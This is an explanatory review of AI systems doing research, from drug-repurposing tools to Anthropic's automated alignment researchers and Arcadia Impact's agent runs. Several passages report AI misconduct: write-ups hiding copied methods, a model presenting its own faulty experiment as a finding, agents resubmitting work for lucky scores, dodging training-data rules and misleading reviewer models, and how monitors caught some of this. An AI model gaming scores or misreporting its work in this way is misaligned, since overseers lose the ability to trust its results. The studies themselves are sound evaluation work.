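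Robin had a broader task. In dry macular degeneration, cells at the back of the eye stop clearing away waste, and people gradually lose their central vision. Robin proposed boosting this clearing process and suggested drugs that might do it. One of them, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, worked in the first experiment. After analysing the results, Robin suggested ripasudil, which blocks the same enzyme and is already used for glaucoma in Japan. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) also reports validation in primary human cells, which come directly from donors. The treatments would still need preclinical and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia.

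FutureHouse's researchers said in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that, as far as they knew, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration before. Critics called the idea obvious in retrospect. Kostoff would probably have asked an eye specialist, who might not have been very surprised, given the earlier work on the wet form. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from both systems as largely straightforward, because most suggest using an existing drug for a different disease. Such proposals can still help patients, as baricitinib did.

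### Accurate reading and weaker conclusions

Kosmos, from FutureHouse's commercial spin-off Edison Scientific, works for longer without help. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers, writes tens of thousands of lines of code to analyse a dataset and produces a report with a source for each statement. In 2025, its developers described seven of its findings. Three matched results that scientists had already obtained but Kosmos had not accessed, and the developers considered the other four new.

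Independent experts checked 102 statements from three of its reports.

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 55 | 47 (85%) |
| What the literature reports | 28 | 23 (82%) |
| Synthesis (conclusions that combine results) | 19 | 11 (58%) |

The synthesis statements matter most for LBD because every candidate link is a synthesis. There were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths, but it is probably lower than for the other two types.

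Some of this drop is to be expected even if Kosmos reasons well. If each statement about the literature has an 82% chance of being accurate and the errors are independent, two statements will both be accurate only 67% of the time, and the inference that joins them can also fail. A report that is 79% accurate overall may therefore be much less reliable in its new claims, and a reader who checks a few literature statements and finds them correct will get too favourable an impression.

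### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

Drug proposals are hard to compare with what scientists would have suggested, because scientists rarely record the ideas they didn't pursue. The comparison is easier to make for research on language models. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto at Stanford asked 49 researchers to write one idea each and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. Other experts reviewed all the ideas without knowing who wrote them. The model's ideas averaged 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.8 for the human ideas, but scored slightly lower for feasibility.

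The reviewers agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, and most of the human authors came up with their idea on the spot for the study. The reviewers' comments were perhaps more useful than their scores. The model's ideas often were vague about implementation, used datasets wrongly or left out the obvious method to compare against. Human ideas tended to be more practical but less adventurous.

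In a follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study. Each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

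Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The lesson for evaluation is less dated. Reviewers who saw only a proposal missed faults that became clear when somebody ran the experiment.

### Copied ideas

An idea can also score well for novelty because the reviewer has never seen the work it copies. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) therefore asked 13 experts to search for plagiarism in 50 research documents written by language models. The experts found that 24% either paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one, and the researchers checked these findings with the original authors. Automated plagiarism detectors did badly, because a model can describe somebody else's method in different words.

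Searching for a proposal's own terms, as Kostoff did, won't find the earlier work if the model has given the method a new name. A search by meaning might find it, but somebody still has to compare the methods step by step.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of training language models, and compared the results with those of SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet, and each could use 3,000 GPU-hours.

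Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have copied this method from ones it already had access to. Both write-ups presented the work as more original than it was, even though the models' reasoning showed which earlier methods they had used. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely.

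GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper, but it still fell short of the original result. This was a single task, so the percentages may not apply to others, but it shows that models can struggle both to think of an idea and to carry it out.

### Different runs, similar ideas

Generating more ideas helps make up for a low hit rate only if the ideas differ. Si and colleagues generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic in their first study, but only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates.

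Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found similar repetition in newer models in *The Alien Space of Science*. They broke down 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring "idea atoms", such as a training technique or a way of evaluating a model. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose 300 combinations of three atoms that would make new and feasible projects.

The measure of variety was the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different ideas would be as varied as the actual set. The score would be 300 if no two ideas shared an atom.

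| Method | Effective number of distinct ideas, out of 300 | Share of ideas with two or more atoms in common with another idea |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, one idea per request | 56.5 | 96% |
| Gemini, one idea per request | 97.4 | 94% |
| Gemini, all 300 in one request | 182.7 | 94% |
| Claude, all 300 in one request | 197.9 | 82% |
| Artiles and colleagues' method | 225.2 | 51% |
| Random choice | 250.4 | 8% |

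Much of the repetition came from asking for each idea separately. When Claude could see the ideas it had already produced, variety more than tripled. This simple fix helps a single agent, but not several agents working without seeing each other's ideas.

The remedy that Artiles and colleagues propose uses two small models trained on the same papers. One learns which atoms tend to appear together and scores the coherence of a new combination. The other learns which atoms tend to appear in the work of the same researcher. It treats a combination as available if it suits the past work of several existing authors. A good candidate should be coherent but unavailable, meaning that it makes sense but nobody is in a good position to think of it. Each combination gets the score

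(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the search avoids familiar ground. The team scored all 3.35 million combinations of three atoms with β at 0.7, and Claude wrote up the top 300 as proposals.

This resembles Swanson's search for literatures that make sense together but do not interact. It also leaves open why nobody has made the connection. Kostoff suspected that researchers had ignored insulin for Huntington's disease because it didn't work, and a model trained on publications can't tell whether researchers dropped an idea because it failed or overlooked it. Artiles and colleagues add that researchers may have avoided a combination for ethical or safety reasons.

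Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave the ideas from Artiles and colleagues' method and those chosen by Claude the same average quality score, 4.03. Random combinations still scored 3.75, and Gemini's choices scored 3.68. Claude had written up every combination, and it could evidently make almost any three atoms sound reasonable. However, after an AI agent ran experiments on the ideas, another model compared the resulting reports and ranked Artiles and colleagues' method first, Claude's choices second and the random combinations a clear last. With ten ideas per method, the order of the top two could easily be due to luck.

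The team also tested whether a version trained only on papers from before 2025 could predict which combinations would appear that year. When ranked by coherence alone, its top 10,000 candidates included 762 of the 2,424 combinations in the 2025 papers, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. But only 29 of those were new, meaning that no earlier paper had contained all three atoms, and about 12 would be expected by chance. Raising β to 0.4 increased the number of new combinations to 40. At 0.6 the number fell to 16, barely above chance. The team used a still higher setting to generate its 300 ideas.

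Artiles and colleagues reply that ideas nobody is ready for may take longer than a year to appear. That is reasonable, but it leaves the strongest version of their method largely untested. The method does produce more varied ideas, though the evidence that the extra ideas are good is fairly thin. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

Ideas can also become less varied after they have been chosen. Of the ten Claude ideas that the AI agent worked on, two were initially about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but eight were by the time the agent finished its reports. None of the ten ideas from Artiles and colleagues' method shifted toward interpretability in this way.

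Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, describes a similar tendency in agents that repeatedly propose a solution, test it and revise it. Different runs of the same agent on the same task got stuck on different ideas, even with much more computing time. The remedy is to copy the agent's work at intervals, start several new conversations from it and continue with whichever scores highest. Across 13 tasks, this improved an average normalised score by 66% over a single run and by 44% over picking the best of several separate runs with the same computing budget. The method needs a score that identifies the best attempt, which fuzzy tasks often lack.

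Separate research groups can also duplicate each other's work if they all use similar models. Fantl (2026) raises this concern about AI safety research in *Dear autonomous researcher* and reports that a short set of instructions can steer agents away from projects that others are likely to choose. Fantl published these instructions in a letter, hoping that agents will find it when they search the web for advice.

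### Epoch AI's work trial

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the requirements on average. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

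In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' answers so severely that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a reader who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it.

Newer models did better in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of six models met the staff standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, tended to stay with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

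That last result is a problem for any system that uses a language model to rank ideas written by a similar model, as Co-Scientist does. If the judge favours the way a model writes, human or unusual ideas may never reach the top of the list. The result may not apply elsewhere, since Epoch's tasks come from one organisation and a model might judge drug hypotheses more fairly than research plans. Developers can easily test for the bias by adding some good human proposals to the pool and checking where they rank.

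### Old problems that remain

Language models have mostly solved the problem of nonsensical links. They usually identify the correct meaning of an abbreviation in a paper, and people no longer have to read past terms like "blood" and "females" to find a plausible candidate. However, SKiM-GPT's filter still kept eight of 24 irrelevant abstracts in one test.

Language models should also find earlier work more easily than systems that searched only subject headings, because they can read full papers and recognise the same method under another name. But a model may not mention the earlier work it recognises, as happened with GPT-6 Astra and SDPO, so a separate search is still necessary.

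However well a language model reads the literature, it can't recover results that nobody published. It can't tell a treatment that laboratories tried and abandoned without publishing from one that nobody has tried. Freeman and colleagues warn that negative findings are less likely to appear in print, which could make SKiM-GPT's scores too favourable, especially when there are few abstracts on a hypothesis.

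Like Arrowsmith, Artiles and colleagues' recombination method can join existing concepts but can't add a new one. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces attempts to make machines invent their own concepts back to Douglas Lenat's programs of the 1970s and considers the problem unsolved. A language model can at least write down a concept that appears in none of its sources, but it would get no credit for this on most of the tests described here, because they reward ideas that match published work or that people can quickly recognise as good.

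## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

In two 2026 studies, Anthropic gave automated alignment researchers (AARs) problems with a numerical measure of success. An AAR's idea therefore got credit if it worked, even if it didn't resemble a published idea or impress a reviewer. Both studies also recorded the methods that failed, which published work on LBD rarely does.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

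People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak language model takes the place of the people. The weak model labels a set of examples, getting many of them wrong, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researcher looks for a training method that makes the stronger model outperform the weak one. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

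The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

"Accuracy with correct labels" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the right answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% with correct labels. A student with 60% accuracy then has a PGR of 0, one with 70% has a PGR of 0.5, and one with 80% has a PGR of 1.

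Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code. Their best method reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favoured the agents. They worked a combined 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 probably comes from fitting the test. *takes on automating alignment*, a blog post from April 2026, adds that people who ran as many experiments could have beaten the agents. That may be right, but nobody has tried it, and people would cost far more than the agents' $22 an hour.

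Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, judging whether maths answers and code were correct. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. It relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less reliable for code.

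The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. They suspect they used it badly, since they had Sonnet choose between answers in one word without reasoning first. This single trial can't show that the agents' methods fail at scale, but it does show that success on small models doesn't guarantee success on larger ones.

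### Where the agents' ideas came from

Many of these methods combined existing techniques. The one that the researchers tried on Sonnet prompts the strong model in several different ways, uses its answers to estimate when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, and then weighs the strong model's answers against the teacher's using Bayes' rule. It relies on expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that dates from the 1970s. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a pattern in the strong model's internal activity that tracks whether a statement is true, then refines the model with an evolutionary search.

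Wen and colleagues found most of the ideas simple and intuitive, and understanding and verifying them took far less time than proposing them would have. Several ideas came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

In an early trial, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, much as an LBD system produces a list of candidates. This worked much worse than letting the agents develop ideas as they went. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and agents that had committed to a list kept spending computing time on them. Agents also did better when they could browse all of each other's findings than when they had to search by keyword, because they came across results they wouldn't have known to look for. Wen and colleagues did not test either result at full scale.

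Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. On maths, for example, the most common answer was usually right, so an agent could choose it and ignore the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries, and the next study had stricter rules.

### Ten failures and a stricter test

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) moved from one problem to ten, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and power seeking. For each failure, five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours improving a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The AARs proposed 1,601 methods in all.

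Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's result on each one was the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero.

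The system froze the short paper that an AAR wrote before training, so the agent couldn't rewrite its reasoning to fit the results. One monitoring model checked that the code used no benchmark data and didn't copy answers from a more capable model. Another compared the code with the paper, and rejected the method if they differed or if the paper left out anything needed to repeat the experiment. Any later change to the code required new approval. The held-out data was stored under a separate user account that the AARs couldn't read, and the evaluator returned only overall scores.

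People still had to choose the benchmarks, and they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each one. With at least four benchmarks for each of ten failures, that was about 2,000 items, but they only had to do this once, however many methods were tested.

### How well the methods worked

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. Methods that the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

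However, the held-out tests were fairly close to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues required each test to involve the same mechanism as its benchmark, in a new setting. For power seeking, the held-out test used different games from the same collection. For deception, it covered lying under pressure but not lying on instruction, which they consider a separate mechanism. A good result on the deception test doesn't show that a method would stop a model from lying for other reasons.

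A more varied test used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another. Here too, the selected methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure, but a method's benchmark rank only partly predicted its audit result. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for each of two failures: deception and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

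| Method's position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middling methods were almost as good as the best ones, which suggests that much of the later search improved benchmark scores without making the models much safer, though four methods per failure are too few to be sure. One of the worst methods had a slightly positive benchmark score but made the model more deceptive than it had been without training.

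Using several benchmarks mattered because methods developed on one benchmark transferred poorly to others. When a team of agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark to work on, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but on average the winning methods barely changed the scores on the others.

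The check for lost abilities could miss substantial losses. The evaluator tested general knowledge, school-level maths and instruction-following, and disqualified a method only if the drop was clearly larger than chance would explain. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a loss of up to 11 to 13 percentage points could go undetected. Instruction-following fell on all ten failures, and on five of them it fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. Chance might explain any one of these drops, but probably not all ten. Anthropic's summary overstates the result by saying that the methods improved safety "without degrading capabilities". In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserved capabilities.

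A method can also score well while making the model refuse harmless requests. In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 out of 100, but a check on refusals ruled it out because it made the model refuse too many reasonable requests. The same check ruled out every other submission that scored above 21.6, which was the score of the best method the agents were allowed to keep.

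### One published method at a time

For each failure, the agents mostly used one kind of method. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. Anthropic says the agents mostly converged on methods favoured in the literature and improved them over many attempts.

These percentages overstate how often agents independently made the same choice. The five AARs could see each other's scores and copy each other's code, so once one method did well, the others had good reason to build on it. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they also switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimization around the middle of the run, when preference optimization began to score better.

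The percentages understate how much recombination there was within these families. In a follow-up on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could use.

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with any data they could build | 4.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning plus self-distillation, with any data they could build | 18.7% |
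| Any method | 26.4% |

The winning method in the last row combined two techniques that researchers had already published, self-distillation and activation steering. In self-distillation, a model learns to imitate a copy of itself. Activation steering changes a model's internal activity as it writes. The agents steered the copy away from sycophancy, then trained the original model to imitate it. Adding steering seems to have gained almost eight points over self-distillation alone. This is the most direct evidence in either study that recombining published methods helps, but each row is a single run, and the result comes from one failure and one small model.

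The agents occasionally looked at more distant literature. Training a model to be less sycophantic can make it forget other skills. While working on this, one AAR found papers on continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without losing old ones. It added a summary to the shared survey, with a recipe for applying the technique to small models. This resembles Swanson's argument, with forgetting as the linking term, but the two literatures were much closer together than Swanson's, since both are about training neural networks.

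### What reading the literature added

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. They again used sycophancy and compared the best scores after 150 methods.

| Shared forum | Internet access | Literature review | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 29.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |

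Without internet access, removing the literature review cut a team's score from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access did no detectable harm, and the team without it did better than the team with everything, which is a reason for caution about the other differences. Each condition was run only once, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same condition varied by more than the gaps in this table.

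Even a reliable nine-point difference would not measure everything the literature contributes. Opus 4.8 had very probably learned about preference optimization and the main work on sycophancy during training, so an agent without the review loses a convenient, detailed set of instructions but still knows much of what is in the papers. The 20.7% is therefore not what an agent could achieve without published work, and no such agent exists to test.

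### Asking for novelty

To see whether the agents could move away from familiar methods, Chen and colleagues repeated two runs with an extra rule. A language model with web access rated how surprising each proposal was, and the agents could train only those that scored above 60 out of 100. An agent whose proposal was rejected could try again without limit.

This rule raised the novelty score of the winning method from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41, so the agents' winning methods were about as novel even without the rule. However, language models gave all these ratings, and they are not very good at recognising an old method under a new name.

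The more novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the original ones. On the Petri audit, the new power-seeking method was much safer than the original. The new sycophancy method was worse than the original and only slightly better than no training, even though it had scored higher on the benchmarks. There was only one run for each failure, so either result could be luck. The experiment does show that the agents could find methods other than their usual ones, and that a simple filter was enough to make them look for them.

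### Human ideas as rivals and starting points

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and a proposal could score zero just because it specified a poor setting or damaged one benchmark. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' figure, by contrast, is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would still be about eight points above the average. The held-out tests show that the gains were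 not all luck, but the size of the agents' lead is uncertain.

Anthropic's headline comparison makes the agents' lead look even larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and humans closed 20%. But the 85% is an average over several runs of the agents' best methods, while the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, which would mean that idea closed between 62% and 71% of the gap.

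The two best deception methods, one from an experienced researcher and one from an AAR, were also very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gave when asked plainly, and both adapted this idea from the same earlier paper. They differed only in refinements. The human proposal focused on questions where the model had given in to pressure, while the AAR paired true and false statements in identical wording so that the model would learn to correct false claims rather than contradict everybody.

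This may be why human ideas did not help as starting points. Chen and colleagues gave 30 new teams one human idea each, and these teams did about as well as 30 teams that chose their own direction. Since all the teams had a survey of published methods, the experiment shows that one more idea from a researcher added little to the hundreds already published, not that agents can do without human ideas.

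Giving the five agents on a team different human ideas did not help either. On jailbreaks, these teams' methods were at first as varied as an even spread across 3.7 of the eight families of method, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run every group had narrowed to the equivalent of 1.3 families.

Wen and colleagues had found the opposite. When they suggested a different, deliberately vague direction to each agent, the team reached a PGR of 0.97. A team without directions concentrated on a few ideas, such as self-training, and reached a little under 0.7. The two studies' results may differ because a broad direction leaves an agent more to explore than a finished proposal does. Wen and colleagues also ran only one team in each condition, while Chen and colleagues ran seven of each kind, so the earlier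 result could partly be chance.

### A test close to production

In the second study's production test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on a large model, unlike in the earlier attempt with Sonnet 4. The model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

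The winning solution used about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that comparison counts only the ten failures in the audit, whereas production training has to cover many other behaviours. The agent was also trying to raise its score on this audit, so some of the 65% may not carry over to other tests. The early version of Opus had also already received some alignment-related training. Even so, the result is much better than half a point.

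In the main study, monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In the others, they tried to get around the rules on training data or mislead the model that reviewed proposals. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, and only one reached the top three for its failure. The figure includes only cheating that the monitors detected. The monitors could read the agents' reasoning, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to hide what they did.

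### Arcadia Impact's case studies

Results have been less clear-cut when the problems were less well defined. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the alignment team at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, describes three projects. In each, four to six Claude agents worked for up to about 16 hours, submitted a couple of hundred pieces of work and competed on a leaderboard.

The first project taught a model bundles of made-up associations, such as a colour, an animal and a shape that belong together. Scores rose steadily, and the overall result was good. But the logs showed that one agent had decided the scores were mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row to get a lucky one. The researcher in charge knew the task well but missed this, and reported that all the agents had stayed focused.

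The second project was to give a model a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, that would survive later training. The scoring was accidentally so easy that the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. The Arcadia team considers this its most successful run and thinks the agents did better because they had no score left to improve. That is plausible, but the task may also have suited them.

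In the third experiment, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. Language models graded the drafts. The post hardly changed over about 150 submissions, because the agents had noticed that the same draft could score 3.0 or 5.75 and kept resubmitting it. The team asked them to try something new, changed the scoring and supplied a human-written draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The team suspects that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this, since it could have suggested that nobody cared about the evidence.

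The metric was a poor substitute for what the researchers wanted in both the second and third projects, but it did harm only in the third. Replacing the grader might not have fixed this, because it is hard to score how much a blog post adds to knowledge.

When the team repeated the second and third projects, the agents mostly did the same things. In the second, they again noticed that the test was too easy and built harder ones. In the third, a different Claude model again resubmitted identical drafts. Both sets of agents also examined a popular package for testing AI models, calculated what share of its code changes Claude had written, and made this their main evidence, though nobody had suggested it. If separate runs arrive at the same idea when it is this specific, more runs will add fewer new ideas than they would if they were independent, and agreement between them is weak evidence that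 an idea is right.

### The same model on open-ended questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the AARs in the ten-failure study, research tasks with no score to improve. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model learned from. They gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, and the papers' original authors reviewed what it wrote.

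The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' reading of the literature impressed them, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they interpreted the experiments badly. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

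The agents had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to the papers and rarely reconsidered the research itself. One result in the persona paper interested its reviewer. Training a model on harmful answers to narrow questions can make it behave badly much more widely, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

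The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, although neither decision was close. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. But Opus 4.8 could already find the relevant papers and suggest sensible hypotheses for both questions, so better recombination alone would probably not have saved either paper. With no benchmark to check their results against, the agents had to judge their own evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research is most likely to mislead people when it relies on such judgements.

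## Attempts to link alignment with other disciplines

The agents in these experiments mostly combined papers from machine learning, where researchers share terms and methods. Bringing in an idea from economics or mathematics usually depends on an analogy, and the ABC model does not describe analogies well.

### Analogy and the ABC model

In his 2012 review, Smalheiser argued that systems ranking candidates by similarity find only incremental results. He thought radical ideas tend to come from analogies.

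Smalheiser's own example linked RNA interference to a controversy about flatworms. In the 1960s, James McConnell reported that flatworms seemed to learn faster after eating trained ones, and suggested that RNA carried the memory. Most scientists dismissed this. Decades later, biologists discovered RNA interference, in which double-stranded RNA silences a matching gene, and found that some worms could absorb such RNA from food. Smalheiser saw four parallels. None was compelling alone, but together they seemed worth testing. His first experiments gave negative results.

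An ABC search would probably have ranked this idea low, because terms like "RNA" and "worm" link thousands of other papers. But a person can also easily overcount parallels. If worms absorb RNA from food, that could explain both why feeding them RNA works and why the effect spreads through the body, so the two would not be independent evidence.

An ABC inference relies on something that both literatures mention, whereas an analogy matches the roles in one field to those in another, such as employer to AI developer, employee to AI system and contract to reward function. A result about employers carries over if it depends only on relationships that also hold between developers and AI systems. A result that depends on employees disliking work, for example, may not carry over. Checking an analogy therefore means listing the original result's assumptions and asking whether each holds in the new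 field.

### Words that change meaning between fields

Biomedical LBD can rely on standard names, agreed subject headings and simple relations such as "treats", and it still had trouble with abbreviations and duplicate entries. Alignment has no comparable vocabulary, and some of its central terms mean something else in other fields. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade et al., 2025) includes a footnote explaining that "agent" means someone who acts on behalf of a principal, not an autonomous AI system. "Reward" in economics is something the agent wants, such as money, while in reinforcement learning it is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model, and the trained model need not want it. A program that matched these words would find thousands of links between the two fields, many of them meaningless.

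The same idea can also have different names. A model is scheming when it secretly pursues its own goals. According to *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), two new terms for scheming, "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", already have definitions in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants. Even if a language model matches terms with similar definitions, a theorem about one may not apply to the other.

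### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward functions that AI designers write to incomplete contracts, since both leave gaps. Nobody can write a contract that specifies what an agent earns for every action in every circumstance, and economists have studied the consequences for decades.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
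|---|---|
| The parties can't think of everything | Designers can't foresee every side effect |
| Drafting takes time and money | So does engineering |
| A court could not verify some terms | Nobody knows how to train a system on some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| One party hides information to gain an advantage | An advanced AI might hide information to keep its current reward |

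The last row fits least well because employees have their own interests, whereas an AI system's goals come from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that the system is still in conflict with people once its reward differs from what they want.

The most practical idea Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from economics is a 1991 result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about agents with several tasks. For example, a teacher on a fixed salary might divide ten hours equally between test practice and creative problem-solving. A bonus for test scores could shift all ten hours to test practice. If each activity benefits pupils by the square root of the hours spent on it, the total benefit falls from about 4.5 to 3.2. It may therefore be better to pay no bonus, even though test scores are easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may also need a weaker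 reward for speed if considerate driving is hard to measure.

This argument assumes that the teacher will do some creative teaching without a bonus. A system that learns to drive purely from rewards has no incentive to drive considerately unless that is rewarded too, so weakening the reward for speed might only make it slower. The result may fit language models better, because they learn a lot of good behaviour from human text without being rewarded for it, and strong training on a measurable goal could damage that behaviour.

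Another borrowed idea led back to the original problem. When a contract can't cover everything, economists sometimes recommend selling the firm to the agent, who then has a stake in all its results. The equivalent for an AI system is to give it the true human utility function, which alignment researchers don't know how to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that this is already the central problem.

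Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield drew mainly on an idea from law. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract. They proposed building AI systems that could consult such norms. The analogy identified a real need, but contract theory didn't provide the method that met it. Today's language models learned from human text that people don't want their vases broken.

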